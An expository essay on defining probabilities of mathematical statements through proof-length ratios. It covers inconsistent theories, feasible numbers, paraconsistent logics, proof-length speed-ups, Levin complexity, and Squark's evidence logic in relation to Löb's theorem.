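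Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, build error into the definition of mathematical probability. They model the community of mathematicians as a randomized computer that keeps a list of open questions and a list of accepted answers. In each round it adds questions, tries to answer them, and moves any it has answered to the accepted list. It may occasionally remove an accepted answer. The probability of an answer is the chance that the community would hold it in the infinitely long run, given what it accepts today. A statement that the axioms settle can have a probability between 0 and 1 because the community might get it wrong.

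In this model, several lines of reasoning raise confidence through Bayes' theorem. For each line i, let α_i be the probability that the community will come to accept it if φ is a theorem in the community's eventual view, and β_i the probability if φ is not. Both probabilities take the earlier lines as given. Then

odds of φ afterwards = odds of φ before × (α₁/β₁) × (α₂/β₂) × …

Any line with α_i greater than β_i raises the odds. If φ starts at 50% and three lines each have α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the odds double each time and the probability rises to 67%, 80% and 89%. The lines have to be at least partly independent. If the second argument relies on the same doubtful lemma as the first, the community will probably accept or reject them together, so α₂/β₂ is close to 1 and the second argument adds little.

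The 2020 model assumes that mathematicians' present beliefs match the long-run chances. In *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science*, Wolpert and Kinney (2022) make this assumption an explicit condition called calibration. A mathematician is calibrated if the expected accuracy of their answers is within a set margin of an oracle's, such as that of the mathematical community of the far future. They prove that for calibrated mathematicians, additional lines of evidence make a hypothesis more likely.

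This justifies a common habit of mathematicians, but it doesn't supply the missing prior. To calculate a probability for Goldbach's conjecture, someone still has to provide the starting odds and every α and β, and nobody can consult the mathematicians of the far future. The 2020 model also doesn't address whether Con(PA) is true. Its questions are about a statement's status in a given formal system, and "undecidable" is one possible answer. For Con(PA) in PA, that answer should get nearly all the probability.

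### The work of finding the number

The objection that Fox's rule needs a proof before it can give a probability applies to the ratio too. *A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements*, another forum post, raises it against any probability that takes the axioms as given. In its example, a friend wants to know whether it's worth trying to arrange 53 pennies into a rectangle. The rectangle is impossible because 53 is prime. The proof ratio for "53 is prime" is 1, but she can't learn this without a proof that 53 is prime.

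She could use a method that takes less computation. The post suggests forgetting the axioms and keeping a few of their consequences, such as the density of primes. Near 53, about one number in four is prime, and noticing that 53 is odd and not a multiple of 3 raises the probability that it is prime to about 75%. Each observation is easy to make and changes the probability, whereas the proof ratio doesn't change until the proof is complete.

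Fox defended uncomputable rules by pointing to Solomonoff's method, which is a powerful theoretical tool even though no computer can carry it out exactly. The comparison only weakly supports using the proof ratio in a consistent theory. Solomonoff's weights are graded, and even a partial search for programs gives useful lower bounds on them. The exact proof ratios are all 1 or 0 where they exist, and no program can even approximate them reliably.

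Suppose that a program S gives every statement a number, and that this number is less than 1/2 away from the ratio whenever PA settles the statement. Theorems then get numbers above 1/2, and refutable statements get numbers below 1/2. By Gödel's technique for self-reference, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "S gives G a number below 1/2". If S does give G a number below 1/2, PA can prove this by tracing the computation. G is then a theorem, so its number should have been above 1/2. If S gives G a number of 1/2 or more, PA can prove that too. G is then refutable, so its number should have been below 1/2. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such program exists if PA is consistent.

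## The result in an inconsistent theory

In an inconsistent theory, every statement has both a proof and a refutation, so the proof ratio always exists and lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the comments on *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, Squark described the intended result as a high probability for statements with short evidence for them and long evidence against them. Whether a statement has such evidence depends on how it compares with the theory's shortest contradiction.

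Suppose the theory has a proof of a contradiction that is c bits long. By explosion, we can add one line stating any statement φ, which gives a proof of φ of about c + |φ| bits, where |φ| is the length of φ in bits. A refutation made the same way is longer only by the negation sign. Since every statement has both of these arguments, they are not evidence for or against φ. Only arguments shorter than about c + |φ| bits carry information about φ.

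### Arguments shorter than the contradiction

Take c = 50, a statement φ of 20 bits and a negation sign of 3 bits. (Real lengths would be far greater.) The contradiction yields a proof of φ in 70 bits and a refutation in 73. If neither side has anything shorter, the shortest proofs give

2^(−70) / (2^(−70) + 2^(−73)) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−3)) = 8/9.

A direct argument for one side, one that doesn't go through the contradiction, can move the ratio far from 8/9. The table covers only the case where the other side can be derived only through the contradiction.

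| Shortest direct argument | Ratio for φ |
|---|---|
| 30-bit proof | 1, less about one part in 9 trillion |
| 60-bit proof | 99.99% |
| 69-bit proof | 94% |
| None under 70 bits | 89% |
| 69-bit refutation | 33% |
| 60-bit refutation | 0.1% |
| 30-bit refutation | about one in a trillion |

These figures are approximate, because the true ratio adds up all the proofs on each side, not just the shortest. Some of the error cancels, since padding a proof and a refutation with the same irrelevant lines increases both weights by roughly the same factor. But the error from omitting substantially different proofs of φ doesn't cancel. If φ had eight further proofs of 73 bits each, its weight would double and the ratio would rise from 8/9 to 16/17.

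The value of c also limits how misleading a short proof can be. A proof and a refutation of the same statement form a contradiction, so if φ has a proof of d bits, any refutation needs at least about c − d bits. Counting only the shortest proof and the shortest refutation, the odds in favour of φ are then at least about 2^(c − 2d) to one. With c = 50, a 10-bit proof guarantees odds of at least about a billion to one. A 30-bit proof doesn't guarantee favourable odds, because φ might also have a 20-bit refutation, which would make the odds about a thousand to one against it. The near-certainty in the table's first row depends on there being no such refutation.

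The fourth test case, PA with a false axiom about the 12,100,000,000,000th digit of π, has a much larger c. The digits up to that point take about 40 trillion bits to write down. If there is no shortcut to a contradiction, c is at least that large. Then 1 + 1 = 2 has a ratio of almost 1 and "7 is even" has a ratio of almost 0, as they should.

The added axiom also gets almost 1, although it is false, because its proof is one line long and its refutation is the whole calculation. The true statement that the digit is 5 gets almost 0. The proofs and refutations being compared all assume the axioms, so the ratio can't show which axiom is wrong. This is an advantage for someone who wants to reason from a false supposition.

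Even here, the approximation assumes that hardly any texts longer than 40 trillion bits refute the statement. With an efficient prefix-free code, those texts have a combined weight of about 2^(−45), while a million-bit proof weighs only 2^(−1,000,000). If many of them were refutations, a statement with such a proof would not get a ratio near 1. The assumption is plausible, since random bits would very rarely produce trillions of bits of valid calculation, but c alone doesn't guarantee it.

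### Claims that only the contradiction reaches

The 8/9 in the example comes entirely from the 3-bit length of the negation sign and doesn't depend on φ. A 1-bit sign would give 2/3, and a 10-bit sign would give 99.9%.

Rewording a claim can therefore reverse its probability. Suppose one language has a basic symbol for "even" and writes "odd" as "not even", while another does the opposite. If the theory can settle whether some number is even only through its contradiction, "even" has probability 8/9 in the first language and 1/9 in the second. The probability also depends on the rules of proof. The classical argument for explosion derives "A or φ" and then φ, so it writes φ twice. A system that requires this step counts the negation sign twice, which raises 8/9 to 64/65. Larger changes to the proof system can shift lengths by far more. If the system doesn't treat φ and ¬¬φ as the same statement,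 ¬φ also gets 8/9, because ¬¬φ is 3 bits longer than ¬φ.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how little such a number means. If PA doesn't settle the conjecture, its ratio in PA is undefined. Suppose also that no proof or refutation of it is shorter than the contradiction in the fourth test case. Then adding the false axiom about π changes the ratio to about 8/9, for reasons that have nothing to do with primes.

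In the same theory, the probabilities for the 10^100th digit of π depend on how the digits are written. The original workshop formula divides the weight of each of the ten statements "the 10^100th digit of π is d" by the total for all ten. The known calculations of the digit are all much longer than the contradiction, so the shortest known proofs derive each statement from the contradiction by explosion. If the ten statements are equally long, each gets exactly 1/10, which matches the value most people would choose only by accident. PA's own notation writes 0 as "0" and 9 as "SSSSSSSSS0". If each S takes 3 bits, each digit gets an eighth of the weight of the one before, and the probability that the digit is 0 is about 7/8.

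### Probabilities that add up to more than 1

Let A, B and C be the statements that some very large number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Exactly one of them is true. Suppose that each is 20 bits long and can be proved only from the contradiction. Each gets a probability of 8/9 when weighed against its own negation, so the three probabilities add up to 8/3.

An agent who bets at these prices is certain to lose money. The agent pays 8/9 of a dollar for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and buys matching tickets for B and C. The three tickets cost about $2.67 and exactly one pays out, so the agent loses about $1.67 whatever the remainder is. A set of bets that each seem fair to the bettor but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a general recipe that works even when the alternatives don't cover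 every possibility. The bookmaker sells the agent tickets on A and B and buys back a ticket on "A or B". "A or B" also gets 8/9 by the same reasoning, so the agent pays 16/9 of a dollar and receives 8/9. The payouts cancel in every case, so the agent loses 8/9 of a dollar.

When bets are about mathematics, being open to a sure loss doesn't always make an agent unreasonable. As the encyclopedia entry points out, anyone who gives a logical truth a probability below 1 is open to one, and that includes a reasonable person who gives each possible value of a far digit of π a probability of 1/10. But a bookmaker would have to know the digit to exploit that person. To exploit an agent who uses the proof ratio, the bookmaker only has to know that division by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, which the agent can easily prove too. The entry also notes that a bookmaker could take the other side of the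 bets and hand the agent a sure gain, but the agent would still be wrong to value a set of tickets at $2.67 when it is plainly worth $1.

For the ratios to add up to 1, the weight of "not A" would have to equal the combined weight of B and C, which is twice the weight of A. In the example, the weight of "not A" is only one eighth of the weight of A. Squark at first thought that an extended version of the system would satisfy a form of additivity. Two weeks later, in *Logical thermodynamics*, Squark saw no reason why it should, and set out to fix this.

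Comparing A, B and C directly with one another gives each a probability of 1/3, and these do add up to 1. But A now has two probabilities, 8/9 and 1/3, depending on what it is compared with, and dividing the alternatives further produces more. Suppose C is split into two cases, one for even numbers and one for odd, and each case takes 5 more bits to state than C did. The probability of A rises from 1/3 to 16/33, or 48%, while the two cases of C together get only 1/33, which makes C eleven times less likely just because it was described in more detail.

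A direct comparison can also discard good evidence. The last digit of the smallest prime above 10^(10^100) can't be 4, because the prime would then be even, and PA can prove this quickly. In the theory with the false axiom about π, "the last digit is 4" therefore gets a ratio of almost 0 against its negation. But a direct comparison of the ten possible digits counts only proofs of the ten statements, so it ignores the short refutation. If explosion supplies the shortest proof of each statement, 4 gets the same 1/10 as 1, 3, 7 and 9.

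People make a similar mistake when they judge probabilities. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The judged probability of A over B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), which is the proof ratio with the strength of the evidence, s, in place of proof weight. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997), 115 people were told one course a social science student had taken and judged separately how likely it was that the student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to more for 108 of the participants. On this account, "not economics" brings to mind less evidence than naming the other three majors does.

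This only partly fits Squark's suspicion that the brain weighs arguments in a similar way. Describing an option in more detail generally makes people judge it more likely, whereas it made C less likely above. Support theory also describes a common error, so it gives no reason to adopt the formula as a standard.

### Computing the ratio

An advantage of the inconsistent case is that a program can calculate every ratio to any desired precision. The search always finds a proof or a refutation eventually, so the claim in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* that a finite number of sampled proofs is enough holds here without exception.

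The program needs an upper bound on r, the total weight of the texts it hasn't examined, and that bound has to shrink towards zero as the search continues. A prefix-free code doesn't automatically provide such a bound. The choice of code also has an enormous effect on how much work the search takes.

In the example, the proof and refutation through the contradiction have a combined weight of about 10^(−21). To bring the upper and lower bounds on the ratio within one percentage point of each other, r has to fall to about 10^(−23). With an efficient code, the texts longer than N bits weigh about 1/N, so the search has to cover all texts of up to about 10^23 bits. With the crude code that writes every bit twice, they weigh only 2^(−(N + 2)), so the search can stop at 75 bits, but that still leaves almost 10^23 texts to check. If φ has a direct proof that is 30 bits long in this code, texts of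 up to 35 bits are enough, and a computer could check all 69 billion of them.

Cutting off the search at a maximum length D, as Squark suggested, gives strange intermediate results for claims that can be proved or refuted only through the contradiction. In the example, the ratio for φ is 0/0 when D is below 70. It becomes 1 at D = 70, because the search has found the proof but not the refutation, and drops to 8/9 at D = 73.

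No general method can set a limit in advance on how long the search will take. If one could, a program could test any theory for consistency by searching for a contradiction up to that limit. Such a test is impossible for the same reason that a general test for provability is. Someone who doesn't know whether a theory is consistent can't tell whether an unfinished search will end.

### Contradictions too long to reach

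If the proof of a contradiction is long enough, another option is to ignore it and trust every short proof. In *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971), the logician Rohit Parikh studied theories that allow this. The paper opens with a quotation about what it means to say that the number 67^(257^729) has a decimal numeral when nobody could ever obtain it.

Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, describes Parikh's "almost consistent theories". They extend PA with a new predicate F, where F(x) means that x is a feasible number, one that somebody could actually reach by counting. The axioms include:

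- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
- A certain huge number θ is not feasible.

The theory is inconsistent because starting at 0 and applying the second axiom θ times proves that θ is feasible. Mathematical induction would prove this in a few lines, so Parikh didn't allow induction on statements that mention F. Parikh then proved that if a statement doesn't mention F and has a short enough proof in the theory, relative to θ, ordinary arithmetic already proves it. Carbone (1999) sums up the result in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* by saying that sufficiently short proofs in the theory establish only true statements of arithmetic.

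This is a stronger guarantee than a large c provides. PA with the false axiom about π may also have no short contradiction, but it has a one-line proof of a false arithmetic statement, the axiom itself. Parikh's theory avoids this because the axioms that cause the inconsistency are all about F. Proofs within Parikh's length limit need no weighing. But the guarantee covers only statements that have a short proof, so it gives no probability for Goldbach's conjecture.

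θ also has to be much larger than one would expect. According to *On Feasible Numbers* (Sazonov, 1995), Parikh's version used a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), with 2^1000 levels, and any contradiction takes more than 2^990 symbols. Sazonov wanted to say that 2^1000 is infeasible, which is true of counting in practice. Parikh's axioms rule this out because they make the product of two feasible numbers feasible, and any number smaller than a feasible number feasible too. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, so 2^1000 is feasible after about ten steps. The same method proves 67^(257^729) feasible with fewer than 7,000 squarings.

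Sazonov's solution was to remove the cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Without lemmas, a theory can include the claim that 2^1000 is infeasible and still have no contradiction of practical length. For the proof ratio, removing the rule would increase c, but it would also lengthen many ordinary proofs, so the direct arguments wouldn't necessarily stand out more.

The participants in the 2013 workshop also tried to work with theories that have no short contradiction, which they called locally consistent. They hoped to build a probability distribution by adding axioms one at a time, choosing at random between a statement and its negation whenever both were locally consistent with the theory so far. But sometimes neither would be. Suppose "short" means under 100 bits, and the theory's shortest contradiction takes 150. Adding some statement might give a contradiction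 in 75 bits, and adding its negation might give another in 75. The theory is then locally consistent but neither extension is, so the construction can't continue.

### Logics without explosion

One could also change the logic so that a contradiction no longer proves everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, last revised April 2026) describes any such logic as "paraconsistent" and cites Niels Bohr's theory of the atom as a case that calls for one. Bohr's electrons orbited without radiating energy, but his theory also included the equations of electromagnetism, which required them to radiate. Physicists used the theory without inferring every possible claim about electrons from this contradiction.

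Without explosion, a claim that only explosion could reach has no proof or refutation, so its ratio is undefined again rather than a misleading 8/9. There is also no longer a guarantee that a program can calculate every ratio. Only claims that the theory both proves and refutes still have ratios strictly between 0 and 1.

In arithmetic, dropping explosion may not even stop the contradiction from spreading. In the fourth test case, the theory proves that a certain digit is 6 and that it is 5, so 5 = 6. Numbers with equal successors are equal, and applying that axiom five times gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. Goldbach's conjecture follows, because every even number now equals 4, which is 2 + 2. The conjecture also has a refutation, because 11 is not the sum of two primes and 12 equals 11, so the even number 12 is not the sum of two primes.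 These derivations use modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A then B", but they don't use explosion.

The logic LP blocks this argument. In LP, a statement can be true, false or both. If A is both and B is only false, then A and "if A then B" count as acceptable but B does not, so modus ponens fails. The inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which the usual argument for explosion uses, fails too. But ordinary proofs use these rules constantly, so a ratio based on LP would exclude many good arguments along with the bad ones.

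Other systems keep more of classical logic. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 that each argument should use only premises that are consistent with one another. This rule would exclude proofs by explosion from the proof ratio and keep ordinary ones. In the fourth test case, the false axiom could still support "the digit is 6" and PA could still support "the digit is 5", but no proof could combine the two. But no general procedure can confirm that a set of axioms is consistent, so nobody could always tell which proofs to count.

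Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, assume consistency until a contradiction turns up. A reasoner may infer B from "A or B" and "not A", but has to withdraw the conclusion if A later turns out to be both true and false. This resembles how people treat a theory they have no reason to doubt. But using an adaptive logic would undermine the calculation of the ratio, which relies on every proof keeping its weight once the search has found it.

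## Which length is measured, and how much the choice matters

The proof ratio depends on the lengths of texts, which depend on the proof system they are written in. Suppose φ's shortest proof has 10 bits and its shortest refutation has 12. If we count only these two, the ratio is 1 / (1 + 2^(−2)), or 0.8. In another proof system that has the same axioms and proves the same statements, the lengths might be 30 and 20 bits. The ratio would then be 1 / (1 + 2^10), or about 0.001.

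Solomonoff's weights don't have this problem, because a translator of fixed length can be added to any program, so changing the computer changes the weights by at most a constant factor. A proof checker doesn't run translators, so someone who moves a proof to another system has to rewrite it line by line, and how much longer it gets depends on the proof. Even if every text doubles in length, the ratio in the example rises from 0.8 to 16/17, or 94%, because doubling all the lengths squares the odds.

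### How far lengths can differ

*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak 1998) surveys what logicians know about such differences. The most common systems of first-order logic are polynomially equivalent, so a proof of L bits in one has a counterpart of at most, say, L² or L³ bits in another. Pudlak considers it natural to disregard polynomial differences. This is reasonable when asking whether anyone could write a proof down, but the proof ratio is far more sensitive to these differences. A limit of L² would allow both changes in the example above.

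Proof systems without the cut rule, and therefore without lemmas, can require much longer proofs. Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, gives a formula provable in at most 253 lines with the cut rule. Resolution, a method many automated provers use, needs at least 10^19,200 lines for the same formula. In general, no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the growth in proof length.

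The choice of axioms also affects proof length. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) with classes, collections that may be too large to be sets, but it proves no new statements about sets. Let t be a tower of n twos, so that t is 16 for n = 3 and 65,536 for n = 4. Pudlak shows that the statement "ZF has no contradiction of length t or less" has a GB proof whose length is polynomial in n, but every ZF proof of it has length at least t^ε, for some fixed ε above zero. For large n, the statement could have a GB proof that fits in a book even though no ZF proof of it would fit in the observable universe.

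Axioms that settle something new can shorten old proofs even more. Kurt Gödel announced the first result of this kind in 1936. Some theorems of PA have much shorter proofs in second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, and no computable function limits how much shorter. The same is true at each higher order. Gödel counted lines and published no proof. Andrzej Mostowski proved the version for symbols in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. The first publicly known proof for lines is in Buss (1994), *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*. Buss also improved a result of Richard Statman's about adding an axiom that a theory neither proves nor refutes. Under mild conditions, infinitely many old theorems then have proofs within some fixed number of lines, although no fixed number was enough for all of them before.

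In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a very short argument for the version that measures length in symbols. Take PA and the extra axiom Con(PA), and suppose that some computable function limited how much the axiom shortens proofs. For any statement φ, the enlarged theory proves "Con(PA) or φ" in two lines, since the first half is an axiom. If PA also proves "Con(PA) or φ", it would then have a proof shorter than some computable length, so a program could check whether PA proves it by searching all proofs up to that length. But PA proves "Con(PA) or φ" exactly when PA plus the negation of Con(PA) proves φ. The program would therefore decide what that theory proves, which no program can do if PA is consistent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

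An explicit example is Con(PA, n), the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. If Con(PA) is added as an axiom, Con(PA, n) follows by substituting a number, and the length of the proof grows only with the number of digits in n. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reports Pudlak's result that the shortest proof within PA itself has at least about n/(log n)² symbols in a suitable formalization. For n = 10^100, that lower bound is roughly 10^95 symbols, up to a constant factor.

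### No computable bound on proof length

Even within a single system, the shortest proof of a short theorem can also be extremely long. Suppose there were a computable function B such that every PA theorem of n bits had a proof of at most B(n) bits. Gödel's self-reference technique gives a sentence G that amounts to "G has no PA proof of B(|G|) bits or fewer", where |G| is the length of G.

If G had a proof of B(|G|) bits or fewer, PA could verify that proof and so refute G, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, G has no such proof. PA can check the finitely many texts of that size one at a time, so it proves G. G is therefore a theorem whose shortest proof is longer than B(|G|) bits, which contradicts the assumption about B.

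Proof lengths can exceed every computable bound even without any axioms of arithmetic, as *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) shows with a series of theorems of pure first-order logic.

There is a limit on how long the shortest proof of a theorem of a given length can be, because there are only finitely many theorems of that length. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) expresses a bound using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number that a halting program of a given length can output. A statement with no proof shorter than this bound has no proof at all. But the Busy Beaver function eventually outgrows every computable function, so no program can calculate the bound for every statement.

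These results have a limited effect on the proof ratio. In a consistent theory, the ratio of a theorem is 1 however long its proof is, so a speed-up only changes how soon a search finds the proof. In an inconsistent theory, every statement can be proved through the contradiction, which limits the length of its shortest proof. If two such systems write statements in the same way, the lengths of their shortest proofs of a statement can differ by at most about the length of the longer of their shortest proofs of a contradiction. In the theory with a false axiom about π, the difference could still be as large as about 40 trillion bits.

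Changing the axioms of an inconsistent theory is an even easier way to change the ratio. The theory already proves everything, so making any statement an axiom adds no theorems. If φ becomes an axiom, it has a one-line proof, and its ratio is close to 1 as long as every refutation is much longer. Making ¬φ an axiom instead has the opposite effect. All inconsistent theories in the same language prove the same statements, so the ratio depends entirely on the choice of axioms and rules.

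### All proofs or only the shortest

Squark's ratio adds up all the proofs of a statement, while Fox's rule uses only the shortest. For Solomonoff's programs, the two approaches give nearly the same result. Weisstein mentions the coding theorem as the link between a string's total weight and its shortest program. The theorem implies that the total is at most a constant factor larger than the shortest program's weight. No such theorem holds for written proofs, and the two approaches can give very different results.

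Suppose the shortest proof of φ consists of ten independent five-line lemmas and a short ending that combines them, and each line in a lemma depends on the one before. The fifty lemma lines can appear in any order that keeps each lemma's own lines in sequence, which allows 50!/(5!)^10, or about 2^145, arrangements. If lines carry no numbers, all the arrangements have the same length. Suppose also that the shortest refutation is a single chain of the same length, so its lines have only one possible order. Comparing one shortest text on each side gives a ratio of 1/2. Adding up the arrangements gives odds of about 2^145 to one in favour of φ, although a mathematician would regard all the arrangements as the same proof.

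Idle lines have a smaller effect. Suppose the code encodes each line separately, so that the weight of a proof is the product of the weights of its lines. Let s be the total weight of all the irrelevant lines that someone could insert at a given point, such as axioms that the proof doesn't use. Before each line there can be no idle lines, one, two or more, which multiplies the weight by

1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s).

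Padding multiplies a proof's weight by this factor once for each of its m lines. If s is 0.001, the weight of a 1,000-line proof increases by a factor of 2.7 and that of a 10,000-line proof by a factor of about 22,000. The effect therefore cancels only if the proof and the refutation have similar numbers of lines. But padding reduces the effective length of each line by only about 0.0014 bits, so it can decide the result only when the proof and the refutation are almost equally long.

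Using only the shortest proof avoids both effects, but it ignores the support that several different proofs give a statement when each might contain a mistake. If length means the number of lines, using the shortest proof is the only option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that infinitely many proofs can have the same number of lines, because a line can be as long as one likes. If every three-line proof weighed 1/8, a statement with infinitely many of them would have infinite weight.

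### The length of a description

Weighing programs that output proofs, instead of the proofs themselves, restores Solomonoff's constant factor. Let W(φ) be the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output a proof of φ, with the programs written in a prefix-free code. Changing the computer or the proof system now changes W(φ) by at most a constant factor, because a program can include a translator. Long proofs with a simple pattern also count as short, so a transcript of a trillion calculations counts as no longer than the program that generates it.

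This change also removes almost all the information about how hard a proof is. A program can go through all texts in order of length, check each one, and print the first proof of φ. Lacerda calls this a "theorem pump". It needs only a search routine, which is the same for every statement, and a description of φ, which takes at most the length of φ plus a constant. Grenet (2018) shows this bound in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* by adding an end marker such as "++", which never occurs in a correctly written formula.

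Conversely, any program that prints a proof of φ can be changed to print only the last line, which is φ. So the shortest description of a proof of φ is as long as the shortest description of φ, up to a constant. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Yates reports has about 17 million lines, but "the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis" describes a proof in eight words. A program that finds this first proof needs only the search routine and the formal statement. It might run for longer than the age of the universe, but its weight doesn't depend on running time.

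In an inconsistent theory, this puts limits on the ratio. Take any program that outputs a proof of φ, and add a routine that reads the last line, negates it and searches for a proof of the result. The search always succeeds, so the longer program outputs a proof of ¬φ. If the routine takes C bits, W(¬φ) is at least 2^(−C) times W(φ). Another routine removes the negation sign, and we can choose C large enough to cover both. The two weights then differ by at most a factor of 2^C, so

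1 / (1 + 2^C) ≤ W(φ) / (W(φ) + W(¬φ)) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^(−C)).

C is the same for every statement. If it were 10 bits, every ratio would lie between about 0.001 and 0.999. A real search routine would probably take thousands of bits, so the limits are loose. A proof much shorter than the routine can still affect the result, but no refutation can count as more than C bits longer than a proof. In the theory with the false axiom about π, the known refutation of 1 + 1 = 2 is trillions of bits longer than the proof, and the search routine removes all but C bits of that difference.

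The ratio also becomes harder to calculate. The earlier method relied on a limit on the total weight of the unread texts. There is no general way to calculate such a limit for programs, because nobody can always tell whether a running program will eventually print a proof.

### Charging for running time

Leonid Levin's measure of complexity makes long searches expensive again. The cost of a text w is

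Kt(w) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t,

taken over all programs p that output w, where t is the number of steps p takes. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The theorem pump loses its advantage under this measure. To find a proof of L bits by brute force, it has to check about 2^L texts, so the logarithm of its running time is about L. A program that contains the proof and prints it scores about the same, L + log₂ L.

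Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, uses the measure to study propositional logic, which builds formulas from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Krajíček gives the program the formula as input, without counting the formula's length, and defines the formula's information efficiency, i, as the lowest value of the measure among its proofs. An algorithm of a bits needs at least 2^(i − a) steps to find any proof of the formula. Another algorithm always finds one within 2^(ki) steps, for some constant k. It works in rounds numbered from 1. In each round it tries every combination of program and time limit for which the measure equals the round number, and it stops when a program prints a proof. The information efficiency is therefore the logarithm of the search time, up to a constant factor. The same algorithm works in PA for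 any statement that has a proof.

A short proof can be hard to find. Krajíček's example uses a function h on n-bit strings that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that never gives the same result for two different strings. For a given result b, a formula states the value of one hard-to-guess bit about the original string. A short proof gives the original string, checks that h turns it into b, and uses the fact that no other string does. But anyone who could find these proofs quickly could also find that bit quickly. The example assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved.

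*The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) gives a related result for formulas stating that another formula has no short resolution refutation. If some assignment of true and false values satisfies that other formula, the simplest proof and the simplest satisfying assignment have the same complexity, up to a constant factor.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. Gödel thought the time might grow only in proportion to n or n². If a machine could also find proofs that quickly, finding a million-symbol proof might take about 10^12 steps. The proof's Levin cost would then be the length of the machine's program plus 40 bits, and its written length would hardly matter. Buss argues that mathematics is too difficult for such slow growth to be plausible, but has proved only that the time must grow at least in proportion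 to n.

Levin's measure also reduces the dependence on the proof system. Krajíček shows that its value rises by at most a constant factor if a program can translate proofs from one system to the other in polynomial time. A factor of 3 could still reverse the order of two values, changing 10 and 12 bits to 30 and 20. But the increase is relatively small when the original value is large. Translating a million-bit proof in 10^12 steps adds about 40 bits plus the length of the translator, even if the translated proof is a trillion bits long.

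The ratio can also be calculated again. Suppose a program p that outputs a proof after t steps has weight 2^(−|p|)/t. In a prefix-free code, the programs that run for more than T steps have a total weight of at most 1/T. In an inconsistent theory, running every program for longer and longer therefore brings the upper and lower bounds on the ratio together.

But because running time counts only logarithmically, long calculations add little to the measured length, including those that lead to a contradiction. Consider again PA with the false axiom about the 12,100,000,000,000th digit of π. Suppose a 5,000-bit program can calculate the digit and write out the formal proof in 10^30 steps. The running time adds only 100 bits, so the contradiction's measured length is about 5,100 bits instead of at least 40 trillion.

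This changes the result for ordinary theorems. Suppose a theorem's only direct proof is a million bits long, both as written and, approximately, by Levin's measure. The written proof is far shorter than the written contradiction, so the theorem should get a ratio close to 1 if we compare written lengths. By Levin's measure, the contradiction gives a much shorter proof of the theorem and a refutation that is almost as short, so the million-bit proof has practically no influence on the ratio.

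## Adding indirect evidence and restoring additivity

In March 2014 Squark built two more systems on the proof ratio. The first, evidence logic, also counts proofs about how probable a statement is. Squark designed the second, posted two weeks later, to make the probabilities additive, which they often aren't when each statement is weighed only against its own negation.

### The ratio as a minimum

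Evidence logic, the subject of *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, finds the probability of a statement s by comparing every number q between 0 and 1. Each piece of evidence imposes a penalty on q, which Squark calls an energy. A proof of n bits imposes 2^(−n)(1 − q)², which favours values near 1, and a refutation of n bits imposes 2^(−n)q², which favours values near 0. The probability of s is the q with the lowest total. If the proofs of s have a combined weight of a and the refutations a combined weight of b, the total energy is

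e(q) = a(1 − q)² + bq².

The slope of this curve is 2bq − 2a(1 − q), which is zero at q = a/(a + b). With only proofs and refutations as evidence, the method therefore reproduces the proof ratio. The penalties must be squared because, with penalties of 1 − q and q, the total would be a straight line, and its minimum would be at a probability of 0 or 1, depending on which side had more weight.

If s has neither a proof nor a refutation, e(q) is zero for every q, so every q is equally good. Squark takes the whole range of best values as the answer and calls its ends Pmin(s) and Pmax(s). An independent statement therefore gets the interval from 0 to 1, whereas the ratio gave 0/0. A single proof or refutation, however long, shrinks the interval to a point.

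The lowest energy is ab/(a + b), which is zero when one side has no evidence and positive when both sides have some. Squark said in the comments that this offers a kind of substitute for consistency, and expected the minimum to be zero in every consistent theory, even after the extension described below. The formula shows this only when proofs and refutations are the only evidence.

### Why a theory can't vouch for its own proofs

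Squark wanted the extension to solve a problem about trust. Suppose someone has a PA proof of "s has a PA proof", but no PA proof of s. Most people would accept s. Taking that step inside PA requires the conditional "if s has a PA proof, then s". By Löb's theorem (1955), PA proves this conditional only if it proves s.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result about consistency. If PA proves the conditional, then PA with ¬s as an extra axiom proves that s has no PA proof. This is equivalent to proving that PA with ¬s is consistent, because a contradiction derived from ¬s would yield a proof of s. So PA with ¬s proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means PA proves s.

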